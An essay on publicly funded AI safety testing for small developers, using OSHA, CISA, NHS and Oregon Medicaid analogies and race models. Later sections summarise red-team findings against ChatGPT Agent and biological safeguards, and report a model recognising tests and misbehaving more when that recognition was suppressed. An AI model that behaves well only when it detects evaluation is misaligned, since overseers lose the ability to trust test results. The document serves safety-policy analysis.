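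A 2005 American health care law offers a partial remedy. Hospitals can report mistakes to patient safety organisations, and those reports are generally privileged, so lawyers cannot use them in court. The privilege does not cover the patient's ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI could keep test reports out of court while leaving an injured person free to commission new tests of the same model.

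Delay may put developers off more than either of these. The next example uses invented figures, except for the $10,000 cost of an automated test, which comes from the low-case budget. A start-up expects its new product to earn $10,000 a week, and a test would hold up the launch for three weeks. There is a 20 percent chance that the test finds a serious fault, which would cost $40,000 to repair. Left alone, the fault has a 10 percent chance of causing an incident that costs the company $500,000. The company therefore expects to lose $50,000 from an unrepaired fault, so a repair leaves it $10,000 better off. The value of the test to the company is:

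20% × ($50,000 − $40,000) = $2,000

The delay costs $30,000, so the start-up refuses. But if the incident would also cost users and strangers $3 million, the test is worth another $60,000 to them (20% × 10% × $3 million). Testing would leave everyone a combined $22,000 better off, after subtracting the $30,000 delay and the $10,000 test.

Paying for the whole repair would not persuade the start-up to accept the test, because it would raise the test's value to the company from $2,000 to $10,000, which is still less than the cost of the delay. Running the test while the engineers finish the rest of the product would work better because it would eliminate the delay. Even then, the company would gain only $2,000 by accepting, so a slight fear of bad publicity could lead it to refuse.

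That fear is reasonable. A large company can survive an embarrassing report because it has other products and a press office, but the report may be all that people know about a start-up. An untested rival could also look safer than a company whose testers found one fault.

### Confidential advice or published results

If the service keeps its findings secret, more developers will probably come, but the people at risk will not learn about the faults. Publishing everything would inform them but probably deter some developers. Some evidence suggests that publicity also changes behaviour at other companies. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, named employers that had received large fines. Other workplaces nearby in the same industry then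 broke fewer rules. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

But those employers had not volunteered. If OSHA had announced the faults of firms that asked it for advice, firms would soon have stopped asking.

Under a long-standing compromise in computer security, the person who finds a flaw tells the company first and publishes later, often after 90 days. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, proposes something similar for AI. Researchers would fill in a standard report explaining how to reproduce the flaw and, if the flaw is a bad output, how often it occurs. A coordination centre would pass the report to everyone who needed it and decide how long to wait before telling the public.

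A testing centre is useful partly because AI models often share flaws. A prompt that defeats one start-up's safeguards may also defeat those of fifty others. A centre that promised complete confidentiality could not warn the other firms, but one that promised only to withhold the first company's name could send them the prompt. Anonymity is harder to preserve when only one company makes that kind of model, since everyone would guess which company it was.

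For a small developer that comes forward voluntarily, the best default is probably a private report with a deadline for repairs. The service would warn business customers straight away if they were in serious danger. It would publish the fault after the repair, or at the deadline if the company had done nothing, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### Free safety visits for small American firms

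OSHA has run a scheme on roughly these terms for decades. Any small firm can ask for a free visit from a safety consultant, usually an employee of a state agency or university. The consultant looks for hazards and suggests repairs. The visit is confidential, the consultant cannot issue fines, and OSHA's inspectors do not receive the findings.

The employer must agree to correct serious hazards by a set date. If it doesn't, the consultant's office has to refer it to the inspectors, who can issue fines. The employer must also post the list of serious hazards where workers, the people most likely to get hurt, can see it. The findings are otherwise kept from the public and the inspectors. An AI testing service could likewise require each developer to tell its business customers about serious faults.

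Consultants have typically made between 20,000 and 30,000 visits a year. The United States has around six million firms with employees, so fewer than one in a hundred gets a visit in any year. Most of the others are shops and offices with few hazards, and there are too few consultants to visit them all, but the low figure is still a reason not to expect small firms to be eager for free advice. The benefit of the visits is also hard to measure, because employers who ask for one probably care more about safety than those who do not, so their injury rates might have fallen anyway.

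The evidence on compulsory inspections is better. California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random, which allowed a fair comparison. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales or the firms' survival.

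The inspectors could impose fines, so the study does not show what advice alone would achieve. The effect of voluntary visits would also depend on how many workplaces accepted them. If only 20 percent did, and their injury rates were average, the visits would have to cut their injuries by 47 percent (9.4 ÷ 0.2) to prevent as many injuries as inspecting every workplace.

This suggests adding some random tests of AI products already on the market. Evaluators can buy access to a chatbot as any customer would and run black-box tests without the developer's help. Longpre and Appel report that terms of service currently deter outside researchers, so the law would need to protect evaluators from claims that they broke those terms. A developer that knew it might face a random test would also have more reason to accept a private one first.

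### Free scans for computer networks

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another American body, comes closest to the proposal. It scans organisations' internet-facing computers for known security flaws, free of charge, and sends each organisation a weekly report. An organisation signs up and says which addresses to scan, and its staff do not have to install anything or prepare for a visit.

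By August 2024, 7,791 organisations that run critical infrastructure had enrolled, about three times as many as two years earlier. But the country has about 150,000 public water systems alone, so even if every enrolled organisation had been a water system, only about 5 percent of water systems would have been using the service. Many water systems are tiny and have almost nothing online, so the share among those that need scanning is higher. Take-up was still low for a free service that takes almost no work to join.

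In 2023 CISA warned organisations about 1,754 devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to exploit. The organisations then repaired, protected or disconnected only 852 of them, or 49 percent, even though the danger was specific and current and many of the repairs just required installing an update. Some organisations may have acted for other reasons, and others may have fixed their devices after the count, so the figure is a rough guide to how often free warnings lead to action.

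Federal agencies receive similar scans but have deadlines for repairs. A 2015 directive gave them 30 days to repair critical flaws, and officials later reported that the average time had fallen from about 150 days to about 20. In 2019 CISA shortened the deadline to 15 days. More money and better software may also have contributed to the improvement. Still, the contrast is a good argument for attaching a repair deadline to free AI tests.

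### What a repair takes

A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code. A fault in an AI model is harder to fix because nobody wrote a line of code that causes it. The imaginary start-up from earlier, whose chat model helps with 20 of 100 disguised hacking requests, would first have to reproduce the failures and work out what they have in common. It could then train the model on new examples of when to refuse, or add a filter that checks requests and answers. It could also stop the model from running code, but this cruder repair would make the model less useful.

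The engineers then need to test the repair by disguising harmful requests in new ways, and to repeat ordinary tasks to see whether the model now refuses harmless requests. Developers will soon remove a repair that makes the model useless to programmers. If the results are bad, the engineers start again.

Suppose the repair takes two engineers three weeks. At the $20,000 a month per engineer assumed in the earlier budget, their time costs about $30,000, and computing might add $10,000. The total would be about four times the cost of the automated test that found the fault. If the public pays only for testing, the start-up still has to pay about $40,000 for the repair.

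A public service could lend engineers and computing time to developers that cannot afford to repair their models. It could also write shared tools, such as a filter for hacking requests that any start-up can add to its product. Because models tend to share flaws, one good filter could protect hundreds of products. But an attacker who got past it could attack all of them, so the service would have to keep testing and updating the filter. Retests should be free, quick and exempt from the main queue, because a company that has to wait twelve weeks to learn whether its repair worked will probably launch without finding out.

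A developer might skip basic safety work if it expected public engineers to do it later. The service could limit this by paying for repairs only at small firms, and by not paying to fix the same mistake again in a firm's next model.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. People who have the old version can keep it, and those who download the new one can remove its filter or train away its refusals. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among the ten gaps it identifies.

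Testing therefore has to happen before the weights are published, and delaying their release is more useful than usual. The developer could first offer the model through its own website for a few weeks while evaluators attacked it, and publish the weights only after repairing the faults they found. A developer that already planned to publish them would lose little by waiting, although a rival might release its model first.

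Britain's ambitions extend to uncooperative developers. A minister said that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). If an open-weight developer refuses a test, evaluators can still examine the model after release. They cannot get every copy repaired, but they can warn the websites that distribute the model and the cloud companies that run it, some of which might remove it or add safeguards. Longpre and Appel would send flaw reports to both groups, among others.

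Defenders can also use tests of closed models as an early warning. Open-weight models currently lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a test shows that a closed model can break into a common type of hospital software, hospitals may have only that long before anyone can download a model with the same ability. The AI Security Institute measured a longer lag, six to ten months, through most of 2025.

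### Evidence that government tests lead to repairs

The best public examples are from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described what the British and American institutes had found in their systems. The American centre discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of that computer about half the time and pose as the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

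AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways to get around the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI trained its filters or enforced its rules. Anthropic said that one method of hiding harmful requests led it to restructure its safeguards, because patching that weakness alone would not have been enough.

These accounts of particular repairs are convincing, but they are little evidence of how often repairs happen, because companies have reason to publicise the faults they fixed and keep quiet about the rest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's tests have identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" before release, but not how many the developers repaired. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements" and gives no count. Both institutes could publish how many serious faults they found each year, how many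 were repaired and how long repairs usually took, without naming any company.

The known examples also come from two of the best-funded developers in the world. A company that can repair a flaw in a day has engineers available to do it, so its record is a poor guide to how a start-up would respond to the same report.

### Following 100 small developers

A simple calculation shows how these losses add up. Suppose a service invites 100 small developers, half of whose models have one serious fault. Forty accept, but ten of those drop out because their launch date arrives or they never prepare the model. The tests catch 80 percent of serious faults, and developers repair half of those found, the same share as in CISA's ransomware warnings. The other rates are invented, and the calculation assumes at first that developers with faulty models are as likely as others to accept and complete the test.

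| Step | Developers remaining | Serious faults among them | Faults lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 100 | 50 | |
| Accepted | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Completed the test | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Fault found | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Fault repaired | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The service repairs 6 of the 50 faults. Developers who refuse the service account for 30 of the 44 that remain. If every developer accepted and the other rates stayed the same, the service would repair 15 faults. If developers repaired everything the tests found, it would repair 12. A perfect test would raise the total only to 7.5, so an institute that spent all its effort on better tests would gain the least.

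The result depends on which developers accept. If 40 developers in 100 still take part, but only 10 of them have a serious fault because those who suspect one stay away, the service would repair three faults instead of six. If 5 percent take part, as in the rough calculation for water systems, and developers with faults are as likely to accept as those without, it would repair fewer than one.

Moderate improvements in both acceptance and repair would do more than perfecting one of them. If 60 developers accepted testing and repaired three-quarters of the faults found, the total would rise from 6 to 13.5. Tests that run alongside development, legal protection for reports and private deadlines could all help with acceptance, and so could customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the testing requirements for AI in government purchasing, especially for critical infrastructure.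 If hospitals could buy only from developers that had completed a test and repaired serious faults, a start-up hoping to sell to them would have a commercial reason to do both.

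## Checking whether free testing narrows the gap

The start-up that turned down a free test compared what the test was worth to it with what it would lose by waiting. A general version of that comparison predicts whose behaviour free testing would change. A developer that cares only about its own profit will pay for a test if:

*p*(*B* − *r*) > *c*

Suppose a test has a probability *p* = 0.2 of finding a serious fault. Repairing the fault would bring the developer a private gain of *B* = £5 million and cost *r* = £2 million, and the price of the test is *c* = £1 million. The test is worth 0.2 × (£5 million − £2 million), or £600,000, to the developer, so the developer won't pay £1 million for it but will accept it if it is free.

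Now suppose the repair costs £6 million. The developer would lose £1 million by making it, so free testing would not get the fault fixed, even if the developer took the test out of curiosity. A public grant of £2 million towards the repair would make both the test and the repair worthwhile.

With the same *p* and *c*, developers fall into three groups.

| Developer's net gain from a repair (*B* − *r*) | Buys a £1 million test | Has a reason to take a free test | What free testing changes |
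|---|---|---|---|
| More than £5 million | Yes | Yes | The developer saves £1 million |
| Between zero and £5 million | No | Yes | An extra test, and a repair if it finds a fault |
| Less than zero | No | No | Nothing |

Free testing narrows the safety gap most if small developers are mainly in the middle row. It also helps inexperienced teams, who may badly underestimate *p*, because a developer will accept a free test as long as it thinks there is some chance of finding a fault worth repairing. But if it puts that chance at 2 percent, the test is worth only £60,000 to it, and it might decline to avoid a short delay to its launch.

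The model leaves out delay, lawsuits and bad publicity, which can cost a developer money even when the test is free. It also omits the harm to outsiders and the value of a clean result, which might help a developer win customers. It doesn't account for managers who would test out of conscience even at a loss. Finally, it covers each developer separately, although a public service could change how developers compete.

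### When rich developers cut their own testing

Developers in the top row would have tested anyway, so crowding out is most likely among them. Suppose a large laboratory spends £10 million a year on its own tests, and the service gives it tests worth £4 million. If the laboratory then cuts its spending by £3 million, total testing rises by only £1 million. The laboratory can spend the savings on anything, including training its next model faster.

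American health insurance gives some evidence of how large this effect can be. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, states opened Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more women and children. The economists David Cutler and Jonathan Gruber estimated in 1996 that a fall in private coverage offset about half of the increase in Medicaid coverage. Later estimates range from almost nothing to more than half.

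Nobody seems to have measured whether free public testing of AI crowds out developers' own tests. A family has little use for a second health insurance policy, but a laboratory needs its own tests throughout a model's development, so it couldn't leave all of them to the public program. Public tests would probably displace the most private testing where they duplicated a laboratory's final checks, and the least where they relied on secret government knowledge.

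### What models of AI races imply

Money saved on testing could make competition between developers more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster. Each team picks the level of care that suits it best, given the others' choices.

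In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Then:

chance of disaster = 1 − *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

There are *n* teams, and their possible capabilities range from zero to *µ*. A high *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *µ* is at least *e* × *n*, the teams take complete care and the chance of disaster is zero.

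Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know more. The table shows the results of all three formulas with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually mean more danger, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by taking risks. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Extra teams then make it more likely that the winner is very capable and had no need to skimp on safety.

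Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a leader takes less care when it sees a rival close behind. If the same holds in reality, a testing service should be more cautious about publishing how capable frontier models are than about publishing how well their safeguards work. It should also avoid helping more companies join the race to the frontier. But the model has one prize, one possible disaster and no regulator, and it assumes that taking more care always slows a developer down. It has little bearing on a start-up that adapts an existing AI model to help with homework.

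Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied subsidies directly in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, although they looked at subsidies for computing power, not tests. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between making its AI more capable and making it safer. More capable systems may be harder to make safe, and *θ* measures how much harder. The parameters *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and capability, respectively, respond to extra computing power.

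If two developers are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely when *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β*, and less likely when *θ* is smaller. The reason is that doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by:

2^(*α* − *θβ*)

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. If *θ* is 1.5, doubling its spending multiplies those odds by about 0.84, and the chance falls to 88 percent. If *θ* is 0.5, the chance rises to 91 percent. The same subsidy can therefore do harm or good depending on *θ*, and nobody knows its value.

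Narrowing the gap between unequal developers can reduce safety. When *θ* is high, meaning that extra capability makes safety much harder, a modest subsidy to the weaker developer brings the two closer together and gives both more reason to cut corners. Subsidising the stronger one is safer, and when *θ* is very high it is safest to subsidise neither. An enormous subsidy to one developer also improves safety, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. But when *θ* is low, helping the weaker developer can be the better choice.

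A free test differs from cheap computing because a developer cannot use it to train a model. The warning from Jensen and colleagues therefore applies mainly to the money a developer saves by cutting its own testing. A public test adds to safety work if the developer keeps up its own tests, but if it cuts them by the same amount, the public has in effect given it cash. This is an inference, since their model does not include a testing service. The model's results were also computed for many chosen cases, not proved in general. Most of these cases involve two developers that can neither enter nor leave the market, so the model cannot show what would happen if free testing attracted new ones.

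The way a government pays evaluators can also change how developers behave. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) simulated 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that gradually copied their most successful peers. An auditor could spend 1 unit per company on good methods, or save the money and detect nothing. Some companies behaved safely only if they saw that their auditor was good.

One scheme paid auditors 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. A good auditor deterred those companies from unsafe behaviour, so it caught none and lost the 1 unit that good auditing cost, while a poor auditor broke even. Auditors therefore stopped investing in good auditing, and the companies became unsafe again. Under another scheme, the government paid every auditor 1.2 units but took the money back from any that had missed unsafe behaviour. A good auditor then made 0.2 units, a poor one made nothing, and good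 auditing became common where it was most useful.

The second scheme depends on the government learning about failures that auditors missed, so it needs a reliable record of accidents. The simulation also assumes that audits are compulsory. If they were voluntary, a company that behaves safely only in front of a good auditor could stay away. Still, the simulation is a good reason not to judge evaluators by how many faults they find, because a low count can mean that the evaluators are useless or that developers have started taking more care before submitting their models.

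### Infant deaths after free health care

Free health care has a long enough record to show whether equal access leads to more equal results. The NHS opened to the whole population on 5 July 1948, which left no excluded group for comparison, so researchers have had to compare babies born shortly before that date with babies born shortly after.

*Tracing the Genetic Footprints of the UK National Health Service* (Martin-Bassols, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) compares infant mortality in England and Wales before and after the NHS began in 1948. In yearly figures from a narrow period around that date, mortality was 17 percent lower afterwards, or about 6.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. In weekly records, which cover only the large towns, it was 7.9 percent lower. Infant mortality was already declining, and a comparison of averages counts part of that decline as an effect of the NHS. Allowing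 for trends, the estimates were 14 percent for the yearly data and 9 percent for the weekly data. The weekly estimates are probably better evidence, because they separate the first half of 1948, before the NHS began, from the second.

The poorest babies appear to have gained most. Lührmann and Wilson (2018), in *Long-run Health and Mortality Effects of Exposure to Universal Health Care*, had no death records by social class, so they compared babies born to married mothers with those born to unmarried mothers, who were poorer on average. The difference in mortality between the two groups roughly halved after 1948, and almost disappeared for deaths in the second, third and fourth weeks of life. Deaths of newborns from pneumonia and diarrhoea, which doctors could treat if parents brought the baby in time, fell sharply.

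The NHS began without a sudden increase in doctors or hospitals, so existing patients had to share them with new ones. Lührmann and Wilson followed people born around 1948 into their fifties and sixties. Among those from lower social classes, being born under the NHS reduced death rates at ages 52 to 64 by 15 to 22 percent. Among people whose families already had access to care, death rates rose, and they rose more where competition for doctors was stronger. These results come from a draft paper and depend on comparing neighbouring birth years, but the mechanism is plausible.

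A testing service could close the gap in access without increasing the amount of testing. Suppose six of ten developers each receive one expert test a year and the other four receive none. If the service shares those six tests equally, each developer gets an average of 0.6 tests a year. If the original six had the most dangerous models, the public would probably be worse off.

Canada saw a similar but smaller change. *Assessing barriers to health insurance and threats to equity in comparative perspective* (Quesnel-Vallée, Renahy and colleagues, 2012) cites research that linked national health insurance to a 4 percent fall in infant mortality and fewer babies with a low birth weight, especially among single parents. *Regional disparities in infant mortality in Canada* credits the health system and related social programmes with substantially reducing differences between regions, although these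 differences began to grow again in the 1990s. Because the social programmes arrived at about the same time as free care, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from free care.

Differences between rich and poor Canadians shrank too, but in 1996 infant mortality was still two-thirds higher in the poorest neighbourhoods than in the richest, according to Statistics Canada.

### Why equal access left large inequalities

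*The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* describes how Britain's Labour government set up an inquiry in 1977 to find out why the NHS had not abolished inequalities in health after nearly 30 years. The physician Douglas Black chaired it, and its 1980 findings are known as the Black Report. *Jeremiah Noah Morris and social epidemiology*, an article about one of the inquiry's members, reports that the death rate of unskilled working men was nearly double that of men in the highest social class, and that inequalities appeared to have widened since 1948. The inquiry blamed income, unemployment, housing, diet and working conditions rather than failures of the NHS.

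That explanation may understate the health service's role. Quesnel-Vallée and colleagues cite a comparison of Britain and the Netherlands which found that conditions doctors can treat accounted for part of the widening in Britain between 1930 and 1980, so unequal care may have contributed. They also note that well-off people tend to benefit from medical innovations sooner. Large AI laboratories could have the same advantage because they have the staff to adopt new safeguards immediately.

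The result also depends on how researchers measure the gap. Suppose that deaths per 1,000 fall from 40 to 10 in a rich group and from 80 to 25 in a poor one. The difference between the groups has shrunk from 40 to 15, but the ratio of the poor group's death rate to the rich group's has risen from 2 to 2.5, so officials could correctly report either that the gap narrowed or that it widened. A testing service should choose its measure before it sees any results, or officials will be tempted to pick the more flattering one.

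Equal access to a service seems to reduce unequal outcomes most when those outcomes depend mainly on the service. *Age specific trends in mortality disparities by socio-economic deprivation* examined deaths in England between 2002 and 2018. Inequality in infant mortality narrowed even though the share of children in low-income households hardly changed. More than 99 percent of births took place under NHS care, and better treatment of newborns was available to both rich and poor. Fewer women smoked during pregnancy, which probably helped as well. At older ages, a person's earlier life has more influence on their risk of death, and treatment can do less to offset it.

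An AI testing service that only reported faults would have much less influence on whether the gap narrows, because repairs depend on each developer's money, staff and priorities, which were unequal to begin with.

### The Oregon lottery

The best evidence on how far free or cheap access leads to better results comes from a 2008 Medicaid lottery in Oregon. The state had budgeted for far fewer places than there were low-income adults who wanted to join, so it chose among them at random. *The Effects of Medicaid Coverage* (Baicker and Finkelstein, 2011) reports that the state drew about 30,000 people from a waiting list of 90,000. Only about 10,000 of them got coverage, because the others did not complete the application or did not qualify.

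Since chance decided who could apply, the winners and losers should have been alike at the start. Comparing everyone who won with everyone who lost, whether or not they enrolled, therefore shows the effect of being offered insurance. To estimate the effect of having insurance, researchers divided the difference between the groups by how much the lottery had increased coverage, about 24 percentage points. For example, if depression was 2.2 points less common among winners, coverage lowered the rate by about 9 points (2.2 ÷ 0.24). The method assumes that winning changed people's health only by giving some of them insurance.

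*The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) reports data on 6,387 lottery winners and 5,842 losers, collected about two years after the lottery, including their blood pressure, cholesterol and a long-term measure of blood sugar. It found that insurance increased the use of care, reduced depression and eased financial strain. Insurance also increased the detection and treatment of diabetes, but it did not significantly improve any of the measured aspects of physical health.

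The study could have missed modest physical benefits because it covered only two years and included few people with diabetes, which made its blood sugar estimates imprecise. The programme was not a failure, since depression and financial strain are important outcomes too. But anyone who looked only at doctors' visits or new diagnoses would have expected a larger effect on physical health than the study found.

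The table matches the stages in Oregon with those in AI testing. The last column is an analogy.

| Stage | What happened in Oregon | What to measure in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | About 30,000 people could apply, and about 10,000 enrolled | Developers invited and admitted |
| Use | People with insurance used more care | Tests completed before release |
| Diagnosis | Doctors detected more diabetes | Serious faults found |
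| Treatment | More people received treatment for diabetes | Faults repaired |
| Result | Less depression, but no significant change in measured physical health | Attacks that succeed against the released product, and harm to users |

The first two rows measure the gap in access, and the last measures the gap in outcomes. The middle rows are harder to interpret. Developers in a testing service will appear to have more faults because testers look for them, just as insured people appeared to have more diabetes because doctors had looked for it. Newspapers could easily report this as evidence that the service made AI worse.

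### A fair comparison

A testing service could copy Oregon's lottery in its first year, when it is likely to have more applicants than places. Random admission would take nothing away from anyone, since some developers would have to wait anyway. Developers that lost the lottery could get priority the following year. The service should not leave an exceptionally dangerous model untested for the sake of research, so the lottery should cover only applicants whose models pose similar, moderate risks.

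Before the draw, a separate team would test every applicant's product against the same hidden set of attacks. It would also record how many faults each developer already knew about, how many engineers worked on safety and how much testing the developer paid for. The team would repeat these measurements after the next major release and a year later. It should publish its plan in advance, including the main outcome it will measure.

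Suppose the main outcome is the share of 100 attacks that a product withstands. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Before | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers that won a place | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Small developers that lost the draw | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Large developers | 70 | 74 | +4 |

The small developers that received the service improved by 20 points. Those that lost the draw improved by 12 points without it, perhaps because better safety tools became available to everyone. The service therefore accounts for only 8 of the 20 points, and a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect. The gap between the served developers and the large ones fell from 40 points to 24. Without the service it would have fallen to 32, so the service accounts for half of the narrowing.

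A pilot has to be fairly large to detect an effect of this size. A common rule of thumb for the number of developers needed in each group is:

16 × (standard deviation ÷ expected effect)²

If scores typically vary by 20 points between developers, the pilot needs 16 × (20 ÷ 8)², or 100, developers in each group to detect an 8-point difference. Good baseline measurements can reduce that number because they let researchers allow for where each developer started. If the correlation between first and later scores is 0.7, about 51 developers in each group would be enough.

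Holding the draw among applicants also reduces the number of developers the study needs. If researchers invited random developers and only 40 percent accepted, the average effect across everyone invited would fall from 8 points to 3.2. They would then need 625 developers in each group, before allowing for baseline scores. But a draw among applicants provides no information about developers that never apply, so the service would have to track take-up separately.

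The comparison will be less clear if the service's shared filters and warnings also help the developers that lost. Part of the 12-point improvement might then be due to the service, and 8 points would underestimate the service's effect. Researchers could reduce the problem by putting all firms that adapt the same open-weight model in the same group. They should not withhold urgent warnings to keep the groups separate.

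A lottery would be harder to justify for expert tests, which go only to models above a published danger threshold. Researchers could instead compare models just above the threshold with models just below it, much as Martin-Bassols and colleagues compared births on either side of July 1948. This works only if developers can't adjust their scores to land on the side they prefer. With perhaps ten expert tests a year, the comparison would also take several years to produce a useful answer.

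There are too few large laboratories for a convincing lottery, so the service would need another way to check whether free tests crowd out laboratories' own testing. It could offer free hacking tests to half of them and free biology tests to the other half, then swap after a year. If laboratories cut their own testing mainly in the area where they had just received free tests, crowding out would be the likely cause. Laboratories would have to disclose their testing budgets or staff time by area, which the service could make a condition of access.

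### How the results could mislead

Developers that receive free testing would see detailed results, so they could more easily than others train their products to pass those particular tests. Suppose their products withstand 50 percent of the familiar attacks but 44 percent of a new set written by outsiders, while the products of developers that lost the draw withstand 42 percent of both. The effect would look like 8 points on the familiar attacks but would really be 2. The final measurement should therefore use attacks that the service's evaluators have never seen.

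A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's tests and their results, reported that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising tests, bad behaviour became more common in some tests. The size of the change varied, so it would be wrong to assume that every good result comes from recognising the test.

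If models in both groups recognised the tests equally often, the comparison could still be roughly fair, although both groups' scores would be too high. The greater danger is that served developers train their models on material from earlier rounds, which makes those models especially good at recognising the service's tests. Evaluators could check for this by including requests that resemble real work in their random tests of products on the market. They could also compare test results with records of actual use, if the developer and its customers agreed. With white-box access, they could repeat the kind of experiment Anthropic ran.

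Some small developers will close or cancel a model during the year. If the weakest ones drop out of the comparison group, its average score will rise even though no product has improved. The NHS had the opposite effect on the population. Martin-Bassols and colleagues found that people born just after it began had, on average, slightly more of the genetic variants associated with conditions such as depression and lung disease, and concluded that more frail infants had survived. Because those infants were more likely to be ill later, a study of people born then could make the NHS look less beneficial than it was.

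Free testing might keep a weak developer in business, which would lower the average safety score of the group that receives it. Researchers should count every developer that entered the lottery and report closures and cancelled models separately. A cancelled model cannot harm anyone, but giving it a perfect safety score would be odd.

The safety gap can also narrow because large developers get worse. Suppose they cut their own testing and their score falls from 70 to 60, while the small developers served still rise from 30 to 50. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, which looks much better than the fall to 24 in the earlier example. But the large developers' products, which may have hundreds of times as many users, are now easier to attack. If 99 percent of users depend on the large developers and 1 percent on the small ones, the average user's protection has fallen from 69.6 points to 59.9.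 Whenever the service claims that the gap has narrowed, it should also publish both groups' scores and the average weighted by users.
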